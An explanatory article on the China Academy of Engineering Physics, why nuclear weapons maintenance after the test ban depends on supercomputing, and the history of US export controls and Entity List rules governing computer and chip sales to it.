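# The China Academy of Engineering Physics and US controls on supercomputing exports

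## What is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, and why does it need fast computers?

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (中国工程物理研究院, CAEP) designs China's nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) places its main site at Mianyang, in the south-western province of Sichuan, and puts its staff at about 23,000, including roughly 10,000 technical professionals. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, from 1986 to 1997, and toured CAEP's sites as its guest in 1994. The US government has restricted sales of American goods to CAEP since 30 June 1997, and much of the argument since then has been about computers and their chips.

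The academy has about a dozen institutes. Most are in or near Mianyang and work on subjects such as explosives, fluid physics, nuclear chemistry and electronics. The most important for computing is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing, which does the theoretical research, modelling and simulation for warheads. Neither its name nor the academy's refers to weapons. The IAPCM is small, with 400 specialised technical staff and over 100 researchers by Hecker's figures, and is less isolated than its work might suggest. When Hecker first visited in 1994, the director had studied applied mathematics in Berlin and the head of computational physics had spent a year at Yale.

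### From Beijing to Qinghai to Sichuan

The academy dates from 1958, when the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran China's nuclear industry, created a Ninth Bureau for weapons development and, under it, a Ninth Institute in Beijing. The institute's first job was to receive and study atomic-bomb data from the Soviet Union. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts that Moscow wrote in June 1959 to say it would not supply the promised model bomb, and that the Chinese carried on alone. Construction had begun in August 1958 on Base 221, a closed weapons plant on the Jinyintan grasslands of Qinghai province. *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (王 and 郑, 2026) describes the plant's old workshops, which are now open to visitors.

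In February 1964 the ministry merged the bureau and the institute into the Ninth Academy. The academy's administration moved to Qinghai in March 1965, leaving a branch in Beijing. The academy later moved to Sichuan because, after the break with Moscow, the Chinese feared that the Soviets might bomb their nuclear sites. Some of the laboratories that Hecker saw in 1994 were still tucked away in the hills. The Ninth Academy took the name China Academy of Engineering Physics in the 1980s.

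By then its scientists had long since built both kinds of bomb. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen device on 28 December 1966, a shorter interval than any of the other four early nuclear powers managed. (Histories that date the Chinese hydrogen bomb to 17 June 1967 are counting the first full-yield weapon.)

Computers contributed to that speed. In 1965 the academy's theorists used calculations to reject one idea for a hydrogen bomb after another. For one scheme they ran Monte Carlo simulations, which follow large numbers of randomly generated particle histories, and found that in every configuration the reaction used more energy than it produced. That September the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai, where they worked in shifts around the clock for nearly 100 days. The computers were so unreliable that the physicists verified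 each calculation by hand. A programmer, Liu Yuqin, entered twenty times too much fusion fuel by mistake, and the calculation gave a three-megaton explosion. The result was useless as a prediction, but it drew the group's attention to the importance of the fuel's density. On 1 November they ran Yu's new scheme on a machine called the J501, and it worked as he had expected. Zhang pieced this story together from Chinese memoirs and blogs, some written decades later, so the details may be embellished. Still, it seems safe to say that even a slow, faulty computer was useful, because it let the designers discard bad ideas without building them.

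### What a weapons code calculates

A weapons code is a program that simulates a nuclear explosion. It divides the weapon into small cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the density, temperature and motion in each cell change over a very short time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step.

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing for the American weapons laboratories, describes the steps of a nuclear explosion that a code must simulate. Chemical explosive burns first, in a wave that travels at 8 to 10 kilometres a second and has a reaction zone only tens of microns thick. The explosion crushes a shell of plutonium, so the code needs a model of how the metal behaves at pressures and temperatures that only a nuclear explosion can produce. As the material flows, shock waves form and the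 flow may become chaotic. Once fission begins, the code must track the number of neutrons in each cell, their direction and their energy. That turns a problem in three dimensions into one in six, plus time, and it is usually among the most computationally demanding parts of the calculation. In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from this first stage (the primary) then compress a second stage, and the code must track the X-rays as well.

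A small mistake about the explosive or the metal can grow into a large mistake about the yield. A kilogram of plutonium, if all of it fissions, releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

Designers used to save effort by assuming symmetry. A one-dimensional model treats the weapon as a perfect sphere, where only distance from the centre matters. A two-dimensional model treats it as the same all the way round its axis, like something turned on a lathe. A three-dimensional model assumes neither, but it needs many more cells. With a thousand along each direction, a one-dimensional model has a thousand cells, a two-dimensional model a million and a three-dimensional model a billion. Real weapons have features that are not symmetrical, and small irregularities can grow during the implosion. Los Alamos explained in a May 2002 fact sheet, *High-Performance Computing for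 National Security*, that ageing materials also develop defects that break the symmetries designers had relied on.

The early one- and two-dimensional codes could not predict an explosion on their own, so their users simulated past tests, compared the computed results with the measured ones, and adjusted the models. A code adjusted this way can handle small changes to a tested design, but it may be wrong outside the range of the test data. According to the National Academies, a change in how a weapon is manufactured, or in its age, is enough to put the weapon outside that range.

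### After the last test

This dependence on past tests puts China at a disadvantage, because it has only 45 or 46 to check its codes against. The United States carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and American instruments also recorded far more about each explosion. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), a review of Hui Zhang's book on the programme, puts China's total at 46. Hecker traces that number to Zhang's evidence that China set off two devices at once on 8 June 1996.

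China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. CAEP was already preparing for this in October 1994, when its scientists told Hecker that they were working out how to maintain their weapons without testing, much as the Americans were. They also carried out a test at Lop Nur, in the western desert, during the week of his visit, but he learned of it only later. Hecker described IAPCM's computing capability at the time as "fledgling".

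Without nuclear tests, weapons scientists rely on simulations and laboratory experiments. They have to judge whether a twenty-year-old warhead will still explode as designed, whether a replacement part changes anything, and whether a proven design will still work when made smaller for a new missile. The American laboratories found this harder than inventing the weapons. The *High-Performance Computing for National Security* fact sheet cites an estimate that assessing the stockpile would take 100,000 times as much computing power as designing new weapons had. The first three-dimensional simulation of a complete nuclear weapon explosion ran for nearly 3,000 hours, about four months, on one of the fastest machines in the world.

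China had fewer tests to draw on, so it had more to gain from computing. According to *High Performance Computers* (1999), by the U.S. House Select Committee that investigated the transfer of American technology to China (the Cox committee), the US Department of Energy believed that China, if it kept to the treaty, would need fast computers for its weapons more than any other nation would. The workload has probably grown since then. US government assessments that Zhao cites put the Chinese arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025.

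But computing can replace only part of what a nuclear test provides. Hecker thinks China will find it "difficult, if not impossible" to field warheads much more sophisticated than the designs it proved in the 1990s, no matter how good its computers become.

### How much computing is enough?

American export rules in the 1990s rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating came from a computer's specifications, but its speed on a real problem also depended on the program and on how well the processors worked together. The U.S. House Select Committee used MTOPS to list the computing speed that different weapons require. In its table, "some" test data means one to six tests for a class of warhead.

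| MTOPS needed | Rudimentary weapon | Intermediate weapon | Advanced or ageing weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test data | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| With some test data | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Without test data | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | More than 1,000,000 |

Test data and computing power can substitute for each other. For an advanced weapon, a full set of tests reduces the computing power needed at least a hundredfold, which is why the committee worried that China might obtain American test records as well as American machines. The committee placed China in five of the nine boxes, from the least demanding to the most, and admitted that it did not know where in that range China's actual requirement lay. It thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS would help with two-dimensional modelling, but could not say how much. A complete three-dimensional model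 would need a million MTOPS or more.

The committee also conceded that fast computers were "not necessary to design nuclear warheads", and the Shanghai calculations of 1965 support this. A laboratory cut off from fast computers can still run a coarser model or wait longer for the answer. The cutoff does the most damage when the laboratory has to judge old or altered weapons that nobody is allowed to test, because that work needs the most detail.

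Hecker cites a group of Stanford scholars who found some of the Cox report's facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted. By his account, they objected mainly to its claims about how much China had learned by spying. He also blames the report for wrecking scientific contacts between the two countries' laboratories. The table's computing figures agree in direction with what the weapons laboratories themselves have said about three-dimensional models and missing tests, but their ranges are so wide that they are rough orders of magnitude at best.

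Weapons laboratories can use far more computing power than the top figure of a million MTOPS, which is a trillion operations a second. In 2023 the National Academies considered exascale computers, which perform about a million times as many, and found them still too slow for a fully predictive simulation of the chemical explosive, the first stage of the process. How much computing power a laboratory needs depends on what it wants to know, and it can always find a use for more.

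### Why laser fusion counts as weapons work

CAEP uses part of its computing to study inertial confinement fusion, a subject that sounds entirely civil. It involves compressing a small pellet of fuel, usually with lasers, until its atoms fuse. The goal of the energy research is for the pellets to give out much more energy than the whole apparatus consumes, so that a power station could burn one after another.

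The pellet is useful to a weapons institute even if it never leads to a power station. The implosion, the flow of X-rays and the burning of the fusion fuel follow the same equations in a pellet as in a hydrogen bomb, and a laser shot can produce, on a tiny scale, some of the extreme conditions that designers once needed a nuclear test to create. Bob Webster, the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme, says in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that after testing stopped, the laboratories needed experiments, including ones at multibillion-dollar laser facilities, to put real numbers into their simulations and check the results. The pellet is also hard to simulate, and the National Academies give its detailed implosion in three dimensions as an example of a calculation that typically exceeds exascale capability.

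CAEP has followed the American pattern. According to Hecker, the installations it has built to maintain its weapons include a laser fusion facility and powerful X-ray machines for photographing implosions. The laser has apparently not matched the energy of its American counterpart. Chen's *China steps up pace in new nuclear arms race* reports an average of five experiments a month that simulated nuclear blasts, citing a Chinese weapons institute. A laser fusion paper from CAEP may be energy research, weapons research or both, and readers often can't tell which from the physics in it.

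### Controls on products and controls on buyers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, runs them. Many exports under these rules need no individual permission. For the rest, the seller must apply for an export licence, which allows a given item to be sent to a given recipient, often on conditions. The EAR's Entity List names foreign organisations to which a seller may not send listed items without a licence, even if other customers in the same country could buy them without one.

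A limit in MTOPS is a control on a product. In 1999 the licensing threshold for computers was 2,000 MTOPS, and a manufacturer could look up a machine's rating to see whether it was above that. Such a limit goes out of date as ordinary computers get faster. It begins to cover machines that any office might buy, and the government must either raise it or process licences for much of the industry.

The Entity List restricts sales to specific buyers. CAEP stays on it however fast chips become, and American companies can keep selling to the rest of China. But to comply, a seller has to know where the goods will end up, and the specifications of a computer or chip don't show whether the distributor ordering it plans to sell it to a university or a weapons laboratory.

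## What was the 1990s dispute over selling supercomputers to China about?

In the 1990s American companies wanted to sell China fast computers, and their opponents in Congress feared that Chinese weapons designers would end up using them. President Bill Clinton's administration mostly sided with the companies. By January 1996 it no longer required a license to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, arguing that computers of that speed would soon be impossible to control. The opponents replied that no one in the government had studied what China would do with the computers.

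### From 195 to 7,000 MTOPS

In 1992 the United States classed any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer and restricted its export, under an arrangement with Japan, the other main supplier. By 1993 ordinary engineering workstations were reaching that speed. Robert Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) describes how the industry lobbied during the 1992 election campaign and throughout Clinton's first year in office. In the autumn of 1993 the administration announced that it would raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested, and in February 1994 the two governments agreed on 1,500 MTOPS.

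The United States loosened its export controls less for China than for most countries. Under rules of January 1995, a company needed a licence to sell China a supercomputer, and the US government would generally refuse to grant one. But since April 1994 companies had been able to sell slower machines, of up to 1,000 MTOPS, to civilian customers in China without an individual licence.

The allies' controls were also weakening. CoCom, the Cold War committee whose members could veto one another's sales to communist countries, closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives its members no veto, so an American refusal no longer stopped an ally from making the same sale.

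The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then sorted every country into four tiers. Customers in Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy computers of any speed. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo. China was in Tier 3 with Russia, India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. A company could sell a Tier 3 customer a computer of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence. Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, it needed a licence only if the buyer was military or the machine was for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. Above 7,000 MTOPS, it needed a licence for every Tier 3 customer.

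For computers in the middle band, the seller had to decide what kind of customer it had. Under the old rules, the Commerce Department could prove a violation by showing that a company had shipped a supercomputer without a licence. Now it also had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or weapons work. The regulations counted deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it was hard to prosecute a company that asked few questions and believed the answers. Sellers had to keep a record of each end user, but some recorded a reseller instead. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sales, told Congress that the government had created a "dishonor system".

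### Were the machines already uncontrollable?

Before the 1996 rule, the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study, *Building on the Basics*, which Stanford University published in 1995. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. They thought controls below 7,000 MTOPS would fail, burden the industry and discredit export controls in general.

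William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the policy at a June 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). He said shops such as Radio Shack were charging less than $2,000 for personal computers that exceeded the speed used to define a supercomputer in 1992. The average machine with several processors had reached 6,923 MTOPS in 1996. A buyer who couldn't get a big computer could also link small ones together.

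In April 1998, Los Alamos staff took four days to link 70 commercially available processors into a machine called Avalon. It cost only $150,000 and had a rating of 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in China.

The rating overstated how well such a machine would perform, though. A well-tuned program on a traditional Cray supercomputer ran at 80 to 90 percent of the machine's top speed, while programs on linked processors typically reached 10 to 20 percent, partly because the processors spent time waiting for data from one another. Weapons codes are hard to divide among processors because what happens in one cell of the simulation affects the cells around it. Experts from the computer companies, the weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency met in October 1997 and mostly agreed that a home-made network could not replace a supercomputer on some problems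 important to national security. They expected the software for a large network to take several years to write. But the American weapons laboratories were moving to machines with thousands of ordinary processors, so a determined laboratory elsewhere could presumably do the same, given time and good programmers.

The case was weaker on how the buyers would use the machines, which nobody had studied. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the decision in *Export Controls* (1998). It found that the Stanford study had no evidence for calling the computers uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes, although the government had asked for that assessment. Goodman acknowledged that the government's data were too poor to make one. The Defense Department hadn't made one either because, according to Mitchel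 Wallerstein, the official responsible, nobody had asked for it.

The two sides also disagreed about the value of delay. Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, and by then India had built its own. The industry thought the sale had been lost for no benefit. Supporters of controls replied that the refusal had held back India's nuclear weapons work during those years, and that India probably would not have built a supercomputer if it could have bought an equivalent one elsewhere. If the aim was delay, foreign progress did not by itself prove that a control had failed.

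### The weapons institute at the weather centre

The CIA had some evidence of how Chinese weapons designers got computer time, in a paper it kept secret until 2003. *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research*, written by the agency's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research in August 1994, reported that scientists from the IAPCM, CAEP's warhead-design institute, had been working on a computer at the National Meteorological Center in Beijing. The machine was a Galaxy-II, designed in China and built at a military-affiliated institute in Changsha. It was used for weather forecasting for at least four to six hours a day.

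The analysts thought the scientists were more likely to be running test programs or pieces of their weapons codes than doing real design work. The IAPCM was due to receive its own Galaxy-II in late 1994, and American designers often ran such tests before a new machine arrived. Foreigners or other outsiders might also have noticed design work, because the weather centre was fairly open and its computers were on a network.

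The Galaxy-II was about as fast as a Western workstation costing less than $100,000. Its makers claimed 400 million calculations a second, and the CIA rated the four-processor machine at 400 to 500 MTOPS. Its clock was slower than that of a Cray-1 from the 1970s. CIA analysts still thought it adequate for modelling nuclear weapons, which fits the low end of the Cox committee's table of computing needs.

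They also considered what would happen if the weather centre had a Cray and the weapons scientists used it. The Cray would be much more useful to the scientists than the Galaxy-II, and safeguards "could detect but not prevent" the diversion. A weather centre was the sort of civilian customer that the 1996 rule allowed to have up to 7,000 MTOPS, at least fourteen times the speed of the machine the IAPCM was waiting for. The paper shows that a sale to an honest civilian buyer could help the weapons programme, but not that CAEP used an American computer.

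### Silicon Graphics and Sun

The first scandal was over sales to Russia. In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. Each ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, so the company needed a licence to sell them to a weapons laboratory, and it had none. Its head, Edward McCracken, said the Russians had told the company that the machines were for environmental science. The customer had used the laboratory's other name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed that institute as a designer of nuclear weapons, as did the institute's own website.

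That same month Silicon Graphics acknowledged selling a Power Challenge XL to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had shipped the machine in the spring of 1996, again without a licence. The Risk Report's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* put its speed at about six billion operations a second, just within the civilian limit, and noted that a World Bank loan had paid for it. The company said it was "very comfortable" with the sale.

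The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is separate from CAEP, runs research institutes across the sciences, some of which had done weapons work. According to the Risk Report, the academy helped develop the flight computer for the DF-5, a nuclear missile that can reach American cities, and made membranes for enriching uranium. It also planned to share the new computer with all the major scientific institutes in China. Under the 1996 rule, Silicon Graphics decided for itself whether the academy was a civilian customer, which was debatable. The headline's "missile site" is an exaggeration, since the machine was in the academy's computer network centre. The Chinese government said that China had bought large American computers for weather forecasting, earthquake work and other research, and called this normal business.

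The third case began in Hong Kong, where a reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute under the same academy on 26 December 1996. The computer was resold before delivery and went to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute in Hunan in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that this was an educational institute. When the US embassy asked, China's trade ministry first denied any military connection. It later said that the true buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the state commission for defence industry, that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), however, describes the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army. Sun got its computer back on 6 November 1997.

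None of the three buyers was CAEP, which the United States had put on the Entity List that June. But the Sun sale went through a reseller, and the order named a civilian customer who was not the final recipient. A manufacturer in California had little chance of detecting this on its own.

### Congress takes back the decision

Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ronald Dellums, a Democrat, led the House committee that wrote the annual defence bill. They added a section that made the government responsible again for judging buyers. The White House threatened a veto but backed down, and Clinton signed the fiscal 1998 act on 18 November 1997.

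A company that wanted to sell a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country now had to notify the Commerce Department. Commerce and four other agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company had to apply for a licence. The act also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such machine, checking that it was where the exporter had said it would be. The rule implementing these provisions appeared in the Federal Register (1998) that February.

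Both requirements had weaknesses. In November 1998 the Defense Department warned that agencies assumed a buyer was legitimate when they had no information on it. A foreign customer could also file the notice through an American agent who might know nothing about the final use. Or the customer could buy a machine below a threshold and add processors later. Reports in 1997 had already described Chinese buyers doing this with computers of about 1,900 MTOPS.

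The checks needed China's consent, which it had refused since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some. According to the U.S. House Select Committee, the agreement let China treat each American request as non-binding, have one of its own ministries carry out the inspection, and refuse any check more than six months after a computer arrived. It did not cover computers that had arrived before the agreement, or most computers, which were sold to civilians without a licence. By 12 November 1998 the Commerce Department had completed one check and had one more pending.

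Even when inspectors completed a check, they could do little more than confirm that the machine was there. They had no training in computers, and finding out what the machine had been calculating would have meant going through its internal records, which was expensive and intrusive. Officials from the American weapons laboratories also said that a computer's use was easy to hide.

### What the Cox committee knew and what it judged

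The committee's best-known figure is that China may have received up to 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. This total includes 23 machines exported without a licence in 1996, 123 in 1997, 434 that companies had said they would ship in the first nine months of 1998, and 23 for which the government had approved licences between 1994 and 1998. The committee had no proof that all the machines in the last two groups had arrived. About 77 percent of the 603 ran below 4,000 MTOPS. The two fastest, which the government licensed in 1998, ran above 10,000 MTOPS.

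The growth in sales after the 1996 rule is well documented, as is the near-absence of checks. The committee knew much less about how the computers were used, and it conceded that there was "limited information" on China's military use of them. It still judged that China "has been using high performance computers for nuclear weapons applications". It did not specify whose computers, and the CIA's account of the Galaxy-II would be enough to support that judgment. The committee made a weaker claim about American machines, that China was "almost certain to use" them for nuclear weapons work. It inferred this from China's need for computing after the test ban and from the number of machines sold.

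The published text names no American computer at CAEP. The closest case it describes is that of New World Transtechnology, a Texas company that pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992 and paid a $10,000 fine. The committee's full report is classified and may contain more. On the public evidence, the committee's judgement about American machines was a reasonable suspicion that the government could neither confirm nor rule out.

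The Clinton administration agreed that sales should be for commercial use only, but replied that no country would accept inspections without notice and that visiting every site regardless of the customer would be wasteful. Hecker cites *The Cox Committee Report* by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), published by the Stanford centre that had produced the 1995 study. It covers Chinese politics, nuclear secrets, laboratory exchanges and missiles, but not computer sales. Johnston and colleagues point out that the United States had not needed advanced computers to design the W-70 or the W-88, the two warheads whose secrets the Cox committee feared China would exploit, and that stolen codes would not be enough to field a new design without testing. This weakens the claim that American computers would give China new warheads, but it has less force against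 the worry about maintaining old ones and does not affect the sales and inspection figures.

### Why the government gave up on MTOPS

The Cox report came out in May 1999, and within three months the administration had loosened the controls again. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised the limit for military buyers in China and the rest of Tier 3 from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, and the limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 12,300. In 2000 the government stopped setting separate limits for military and civilian buyers, and that October the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the single limit at 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000 in January 2001, the sixth revision of Clinton's presidency. In March 2002, under George W. Bush, the Bureau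 of Export Administration (2002) raised it to 190,000, nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure.

The limits were following the market. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that Intel's new Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached about 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China would have covered many ordinary office machines. The Stanford forecast about supply had proved broadly right, despite gaps in the evidence. Inspections never caught up with sales, and in January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers it no longer controlled.

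By then few people defended MTOPS as a unit. The General Accounting Office, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended abandoning it in 2000 and 2001. MTOPS depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not measure how quickly a machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. It also worked badly for clusters, because a buyer could assemble a machine above the limit from parts below it. Its defenders said an imperfect measure was better than none. Clinton said in January 2001 that he would have ended the computer controls altogether if the 1997 act had not required them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions that did so.

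In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance. It measures how fast a computer can add and multiply long decimal numbers, in weighted trillions of operations a second. Critics said the change merely swapped one measure of speed for another.

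## What does the Entity List forbid, and how have the rules on CAEP changed since 1997?

The repeated increases in the speed limit made no difference to CAEP, because since 30 June 1997 an American company has needed a licence to send it anything that falls under the EAR, whether a supercomputer or an office printer. Most of the later changes have dealt with other ways for CAEP to get computing power: companies linked to it, other institutions' supercomputers, chips made outside the United States and, since November 2026, machines rented abroad.

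### The listing of 30 June 1997

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997, and by June it named only Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. Before the list was five months old, the Bureau of Export Administration added nuclear institutions in five countries: CAEP in China, the Russian weapons laboratories Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, two atomic research centres in India, two laboratories in Pakistan and the Israeli nuclear centre at Dimona.

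CAEP's entry listed Ninth Academy as an alternative name and named fifteen of the academy's parts. Eleven were institutes in the Mianyang area. The others were a special materials factory, the Southwest Computing Center, the IAPCM in Beijing and the High Power Laser Laboratory in Shanghai. A company that received an order from any of them could now look up the name on the list.

The licence requirement covered "all items subject to the EAR". That includes EAR99 items, a class that covers most ordinary commercial products and that companies can usually send to China without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) added twelve more Chinese organisations but set easier terms for seven of them, which companies could still supply with EAR99 goods without a licence.

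The 1997 notice did not specify how officials would judge applications. By November 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (1998) gave the policy for reviewing exports to CAEP as "case-by-case basis", so officials could approve a sale they thought harmless.

The news that Chelyabinsk-70 had bought Silicon Graphics computers led to pressure to publish names. Congress was also worried about how many supercomputers China had bought, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997). The legal authority came from an initiative that President George H. W. Bush began in 1990. *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997) reported that the Clinton administration had argued for years over publishing a list. The State Department did not want to damage relations with the governments concerned, and the intelligence agencies feared exposing their sources. Gary Milhollin,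 who campaigned against the computer sales, called the resulting list "incredibly small".

The notice gives no reason for any individual listing, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) gives a single reason for all of them, that they were "involved in developing weapons of mass destruction" or missiles to deliver them. CAEP fitted that description through its work for China. The rule does not support the claim that Washington listed CAEP for its dealings with Pakistan, whose laboratories have separate entries. The Bureau listed many more Indian and Pakistani organisations in November 1998, in a separate action that did not change CAEP's entry.

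### Who needs a licence

Even before the listing, a seller needed a licence if it knew that its goods would be used in nuclear weapons work. But as in the Silicon Graphics case, it was hard to prove what the seller knew. Now that CAEP is listed, the seller needs a licence whatever the intended use, even if CAEP wanted a computer only for its payroll.

The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Control Policy*, apply the licence requirement whenever a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, whether as buyer, intermediary or final user. The seller does not have to be American. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, which the 1998 list did not mention. A distributor in Shanghai that sells an American-made processor to the IAPCM therefore needs a US licence, even though the processor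 never leaves China.

This rule is hard to enforce. American officials have little power over a Chinese distributor with no business in the United States, and the manufacturer that supplied the distributor has generally broken no rule if it neither knew nor had reason to know where the processor would go next.

American citizens, residents and companies must also have a licence to support the design or maintenance of nuclear explosive devices in China, even if the goods involved have no connection with the United States. Support includes any service they know may help. An American engineer would therefore need a licence to repair an entirely Chinese computer for CAEP's warhead designers.

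### When a foreign chip is "subject to the EAR"

An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. But factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips, including many designed by American companies such as Nvidia. A foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR only if it meets certain tests.

Under one test, a foreign product bound for China is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few sensitive products, any amount is enough. This test can cover a server assembled in Taiwan around American processors, but it is less likely to cover a single chip, which may contain no American parts.

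Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. A Taiwanese chip with no American parts can therefore be subject to the EAR because it was made using American machines. But the rule has several versions, each limited to particular items and to particular buyers, destinations or uses. For example, the version the United States wrote in 2020 for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei did not cover sales to CAEP.

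So a licence requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" does not cover every chip made with American help. Its scope depends on rules that the government can widen without amending CAEP's entry.

### Ten affiliates and a stricter policy

CAEP's entry hardly changed for 23 years. In May 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration added an alias, because the Southwest Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry was also known as CAEP's 902 Institute. The policy of reviewing licence applications case by case did not change.

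The main revision took effect on 5 June 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) listed ten organisations that it described as owned by, operated by or directly affiliated with CAEP. The bureau said they had procured American goods for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Unlike the 1997 notice, the rule also stated outright that CAEP was responsible for the research, development and testing of China's nuclear weapons.

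Several of the ten have the names of scientific institutes, such as the Beijing Computational Science Research Center and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research. Others sound like trading firms, such as China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation and Sichuan Zhonghe Import and Export Trade. BIS gave 64 Mianshan Road, Mianyang, as one of the addresses for Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics, and added the same address to CAEP's own entry that day. Before then, a seller who checked the list for the company's name would not have found it.

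BIS also changed its policy on license applications for CAEP from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, and applied the same policy to the ten affiliates. Officials now refuse an application unless the applicant can show good reason to grant it.

The practical effect of this is hard to judge. Officials could already refuse any sale to a nuclear weapons laboratory, few companies may have applied for licences, and neither policy affects sellers who don't apply. Adding the affiliates probably had more effect, because it gave honest sellers ten more names to check.

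### The supercomputer builders

Weapons scientists can also use another organisation's computer, as the IAPCM's scientists did at the weather centre in the 1990s. In February 2015 the United States listed the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, along with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the military university in Changsha that had built the Galaxy-II.

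NUDT used American processors and circuit boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) repeats the 2015 finding that these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a term that covers research, design, testing and maintenance in the regulations. The finding directly links American chips to Chinese nuclear weapons work, but BIS stated it as a belief, and the quoted passage doesn't name CAEP as the user or give the evidence.

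BIS gave broader reasons for later listings. In June 2019 it listed five organisations, including the computer maker Sugon, for their part in exascale computing and their ties to the Chinese military. It added seven more in April 2021. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds Chinese Supercomputing Centers and Companies to Entity List* (2021) names them as the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Sunway Microelectronics and the chip designer Phytium.

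BIS accused the seven of building supercomputers for China's "military actors", its military modernisation "and/or weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". That wording doesn't specify which of the seven, if any, had done nuclear work. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) also quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, but she was speaking about supercomputers in general when she said they were vital for developing many modern weapons, including nuclear ones.

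The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced the addition of 80 more entities from several countries to the Entity List, and gave limiting China's exascale computing for military use as one aim.

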